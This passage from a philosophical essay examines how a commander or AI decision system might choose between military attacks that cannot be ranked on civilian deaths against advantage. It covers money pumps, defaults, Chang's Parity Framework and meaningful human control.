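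The program's display may strongly affect how the commander decides. If it reports only that attack B is "proportionate", the commander can't see the exchange rate and may simply agree. The program could instead report that B is acceptable only if a point of advantage justifies at least 2.4 civilian deaths. The commander would then have to decide whether it does, and a lawyer could later ask why. This figure still depends on the advantage score, so the commander would also need to see how the staff arrived at a 5.

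## How to act when neither option is better

A commander who can't rank attacks A and B may still have to carry out one of them. A has 4 expected deaths and an advantage score of 2, while B has 12 expected deaths and a score of 5. If he chooses B, he seems to accept at least 2.67 additional deaths per additional point of advantage. A sceptic can therefore argue that every choice reveals an exchange rate, and that it makes no practical difference whether the options were unranked.

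### Picking and preferring

The sceptic is relying on revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer what people prefer from what they choose. As Wang points out, the theory assumes completeness, so it can't be used to prove that the commander had a preference. He may have picked B without thinking it better. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that an agent that has to choose may choose arbitrarily, and that this doesn't even show indifference.

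Picking and preferring lead to different behaviour. A commander who prefers B has a reason to object if a colleague replaces it with A, but one who merely picked B does not, and he can pick A next time without having changed his mind. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book defending the axioms of expected utility theory, Gustafsson (2022) agrees that indifference and a lack of ranking must also differ in practice. Otherwise, someone could relabel every case of indifference as a lack of ranking and nobody could tell. He settles on the difference that the small-improvement test detects.

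The sceptic has a better argument when there are many decisions. Suppose again that every rate from 2 to 5 deaths per point is admissible. On Monday the commander chooses between A and B. On Tuesday he chooses between G, with 1 expected death and an advantage of 1, and H, with 10 expected deaths and an advantage of 3. Both pairs are unranked, so he may pick either option each day.

| Monday and Tuesday | Total deaths | Total advantage |
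|---|---|---|
| A and G | 5 | 3 |
| A and H | 14 | 5 |
| B and G | 13 | 6 |
| B and H | 22 | 8 |

If he picks A and then H, he accepts one more death and gains one less point of advantage than if he had picked B and then G, although neither choice was a mistake by itself. Using the same exchange rate on both days would have prevented this, which is a good reason to adopt a consistent policy. But any rate in the range would have prevented it, so the policy isn't evidence of what a point of advantage is worth.

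### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards. Suppose the commander's staff have prepared A+, which is A with one fewer expected death. Like A, it is unranked against B.

1. Headquarters offers to replace A+ with B. B isn't worse than A+, so he may accept.
2. Headquarters then offers to replace B with A. A isn't worse than B, so he may accept again.
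3. He ends up with A, which has one more expected death than A+ and no more advantage.

Gustafsson's main premise is that it is irrational to knowingly accept a loss to get something you could have kept without one. Here the loss is an expected death. But nothing forced the commander to accept both offers, so the argument shows only that unranked options permit the loss.

*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a rule to prevent this, which is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. Having given up A+, the commander must refuse A and keep B. If he knows which offers are coming, plans ahead, and has transitive preferences, the rule never makes him act against a preference. Keeping B would go against his preferences only if B were worse than A. But then B would also be worse than A+, and he would have refused to give up A+ because he could end up only with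 B or A, both of which are worse.

Gustafsson gives a stronger version in which the loss is compulsory. In the case of the attacks, the commander starts with A+ and receives up to four offers, and the series ends if the commander accepts one.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, with 4 deaths | He gets offer 2 |
| 2 | A worse version of A, with 5 deaths | He gets offer 3 |
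| 3 | B, with 12 deaths | He gets offer 4 |
| 4 | A worse version of B, with 13 deaths | He keeps A+, with 3 deaths |

This version adds a principle of precaution: don't take a path that might lead to something worse than a sure option and can't lead to anything better. The commander reasons backwards from the last offer:

1. At offer 4, the options are unranked, so he might choose either.
2. At offer 3, refusing might therefore leave him with 13 deaths instead of B's 12, and can't lead to anything better than B. He would accept B.
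3. At offer 2, the choice is really between the 5-death version of A and B. These are unranked, so he might choose either.
4. At offer 1, refusing might leave him with 5 deaths instead of A's 4. It can't lead to anything better than A, because he would never get past offer 3 to keep A+. He accepts A.

He could have kept A+ by refusing every offer. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they force such a loss in any possible situation, even if nobody will ever make these four offers. He also denies that completeness is too demanding for a limited mind. A person needs only a way to rank two options when they come up, just as a calculator can work out sums without storing them all.

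The rule about rejected options blocks this version too. A commander who has refused B won't accept the worse version of B, so refusing offer 3 guarantees A+. Gustafsson excludes such rules by assuming "decision-tree separability", the principle that what is rational now depends only on what can still happen.

The principle of ignoring past choices has some appeal. If two commanders must each choose between A and B, and one of them turned down A+ an hour ago, the rule requires that commander to pick B but lets the other pick A. B has eight more expected deaths, and the targets and civilians are the same for both commanders. But ignoring the past would let a commander switch from A+ to B and then from B to A. He may not switch directly from A+ to A, because an attacker who can gain the same advantage with fewer civilian deaths must do so. A commander would do better to compare whole plans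 before the first offer. He can keep A+ or switch to B and stay there, but he should rule out switching twice.

An army keeps records and plans operations as a whole, so the risk of a money pump gives it little reason to invent a complete ranking. Software that treats each choice as new is at greater risk. If it picks freely among attacks it can't rank, it should at least store the ones it has turned down.

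### Coins and defaults

The simplest way to choose between two unranked options is to pick one at random. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, think it worth considering whether a robot could treat both options as good enough and flip a coin. Wang adds that randomising is fast, uses few resources, and may be fairer.

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, objects that when two options are on a par, only a reason outside the comparison, such as a lack of time, could make it permissible to flip a coin. Wang thinks it depends on the stakes, and that a coin is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but seems wrong for the choice facing Sartre's student. A coin also weakens accountability, because it breaks the causal link between the chooser's state of mind and the result. A commander could tell an investigator why A and B were both acceptable,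 but not why he carried out B rather than A. Flipping a coin on both Monday and Tuesday would also produce the wasteful combination of A and H a quarter of the time.

A fixed default is more predictable. An attack is in the contested zone if it is acceptable at some admissible rates and excessive at others. For an advantage of 5, the zone runs from just above 10 expected deaths to 25, so it includes B. If nobody can correctly say that B's harm would be excessive, the law as worded permits B. Haque's stricter standard would forbid it, because B isn't clearly proportionate.

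Whoever sets a default for the contested zone also chooses an exchange rate, so neither default is neutral. Always refraining in the zone gives the same verdicts as a fixed rate of 2 deaths per point, the low end of the range, and always attacking gives the same verdicts as a fixed rate of 5, the high end.

The best argument for refraining is that an army can often attack later but can't undo a death. But if B would destroy a rocket battery, the battery keeps firing while the army waits. An enemy who learns the default could also protect the battery by keeping 11 civilians next to it, while a more permissive default would force it to keep 26 there. The people who set the default should have to give such reasons for their choice openly.

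### Can a commitment settle it?

Chang thinks that people can do more than pick. Someone choosing between partners who are on a par can commit to one of them, and the commitment gives her a new reason that can make him the best choice for her. She can also "drift", choosing him for his good qualities without committing to him, and he then remains on a par with the others.

Her proposal for AI design, the Parity Framework, builds on this. A machine would have four possible outputs: choose the first option, choose the second, flip a coin, or report a hard choice. In a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) gives the example of a hiring committee whose software reports that two candidates are on a par. One is more productive and the other is a more creative team player. If the committee commits to productivity, the software makes the smallest change to its weights that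 puts the productive candidate first and preserves its earlier rankings. If the committee drifts towards that candidate without committing, the software records the choice but continues to treat the pair as hard.

The same procedure would work for the attacks. If a commander commits to sparing civilians, the smallest change that puts A above B is to lower the top of the range from 5 to just under 2.67. If he commits to military advantage, the bottom rises to just over 2.67, and from then on the system would approve any attack with up to 2.67 deaths per point without asking anyone.

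Chang welcomes the fact that earlier commitments affect later results, because she thinks human values develop this way. That is plausible for a firm deciding what kind of employer to be, but much less so for the law of war. Two units could start with the same range and end up with different limits because they happened to face different targets first. Someone who commits to a partner mainly shapes her own life, whereas a commander's commitment would increase the harm to other people. The legal question is what a reasonable commander would decide, and a commander can't make excessive harm proportionate by committing to it. A commitment might legitimately settle a choice between two attacks that are both clearly lawful, but it shouldn't change the limit of what is lawful.

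Chang argues that a person must actually make the commitment. Even a perfect prediction of it could not replace it, because the value comes from the act of committing. If software changed its weights without a real commitment, it would start treating some choices as easy when they are still hard for the people it serves. This argument depends on her view that the will can create reasons. But she thinks the framework could be useful even if she is wrong about what makes choices hard, since its mathematics would allow other interpretations. According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, the model is still being developed with support from a British government research grant.

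Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from Chang's theory. He argues that people often have no settled preference until they choose, so there is no reward function for a machine to learn from their behaviour. His example is fairness in hiring. Researchers have proved that several reasonable mathematical definitions of fairness generally can't all hold at once, and he thinks some of them are on a par. Someone has to commit to one, and he thinks only people can. But his argument against scalar rewards doesn't apply to every kind of AI. A model with two utilities per attack can report that A and B are unranked, so it can detect a hard choice even if he is right that only people can settle it.

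Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that robots can't commit, because they lack "normative powers", the abilities people use to create reasons and duties by promising or signing contracts. They also doubt that designers can commit on a robot's behalf. A robot programmed to prefer A to B would no longer recognise the choice as hard, and it would soon meet new hard choices. Likewise, in the example of the attacks, cutting the range to just under 2.67 ranks A above B but leaves A and B+ unranked. The designers may also lack the standing to decide, just as nobody outside a meeting can make its decisions in advance.

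Wang calls this the Resolution Problem. An agent resolves a hard choice by forming a preference where it had none, through deliberation and without learning anything new about the options. Wang argues that an AI agent would have to revise its own objectives to do this, and that existing systems revise theirs only within learning rules that people designed. A system that drops all but one of its exchange rates will produce an answer, but Wang would count that as picking rather than resolving the choice.

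It isn't clear that machines should have this ability. An agent that can change its objectives might change them for the worse, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. People may also want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves. On the other side, Wang notes that deferring to a person may sometimes be too slow when picking at random is inappropriate. If AI agents can ever be accountable for hard choices, they would also need to resolve those choices themselves. Wang leaves the question open. For contested attacks, the case for letting machines resolve hard choices looks weak, because accountable people can set a default in advance to cover urgent cases.

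AI could have the more modest role of helping the person who commits to an option. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, thinks AI can help people create new reasons for one of the options, but can't make the choice rational if the options' values don't already determine which one to choose.

### Leaving the judgment to a person

Chang's framework depends on someone being available to answer. She accepts that this may make AI too inefficient for some uses, and thinks a field full of hard choices is less suitable for AI anyway. Wang is more worried about the drawbacks. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be pointless and dangerous, and Wang expects similar problems in military use.

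Flagging contested attacks for human judgment could give officers more cases than they can consider carefully. If a system flags 90 attacks a day and each needs 20 minutes of thought, one day's cases require 30 hours of an officer's time. The army must then add officers, accept hurried judgments, or narrow the range of cases it treats as contested. According to an account of military teams from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people must make all the moral decisions, so designers have to give them enough time and information.

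Even an officer with plenty of time may get little help from the system's explanation. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) examines a standard with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person must understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for it. He argues that both conditions are hard to meet when the reasons don't favour either option. A system could weigh every relevant fact about A and B correctly and still have no basis for recommending one over the other. If it recommends B anyway, listing the reasons for B won't explain why it didn't recommend A.

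The demand for meaningful human control came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects that are too unpredictable, and restrict the rest. A looser 2023 directive from the US Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues for banning weapons with no human involvement but allowing some that act under human supervision, subject to strict conditions.

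A weapon that needs a person's approval before each attack will refrain if nobody answers, while a weapon that a person only supervises and can stop will attack. If the officer is too busy to respond about attack B, the first arrangement therefore gives the same result as a rate of 2, and the second gives the same result as a rate of 5.
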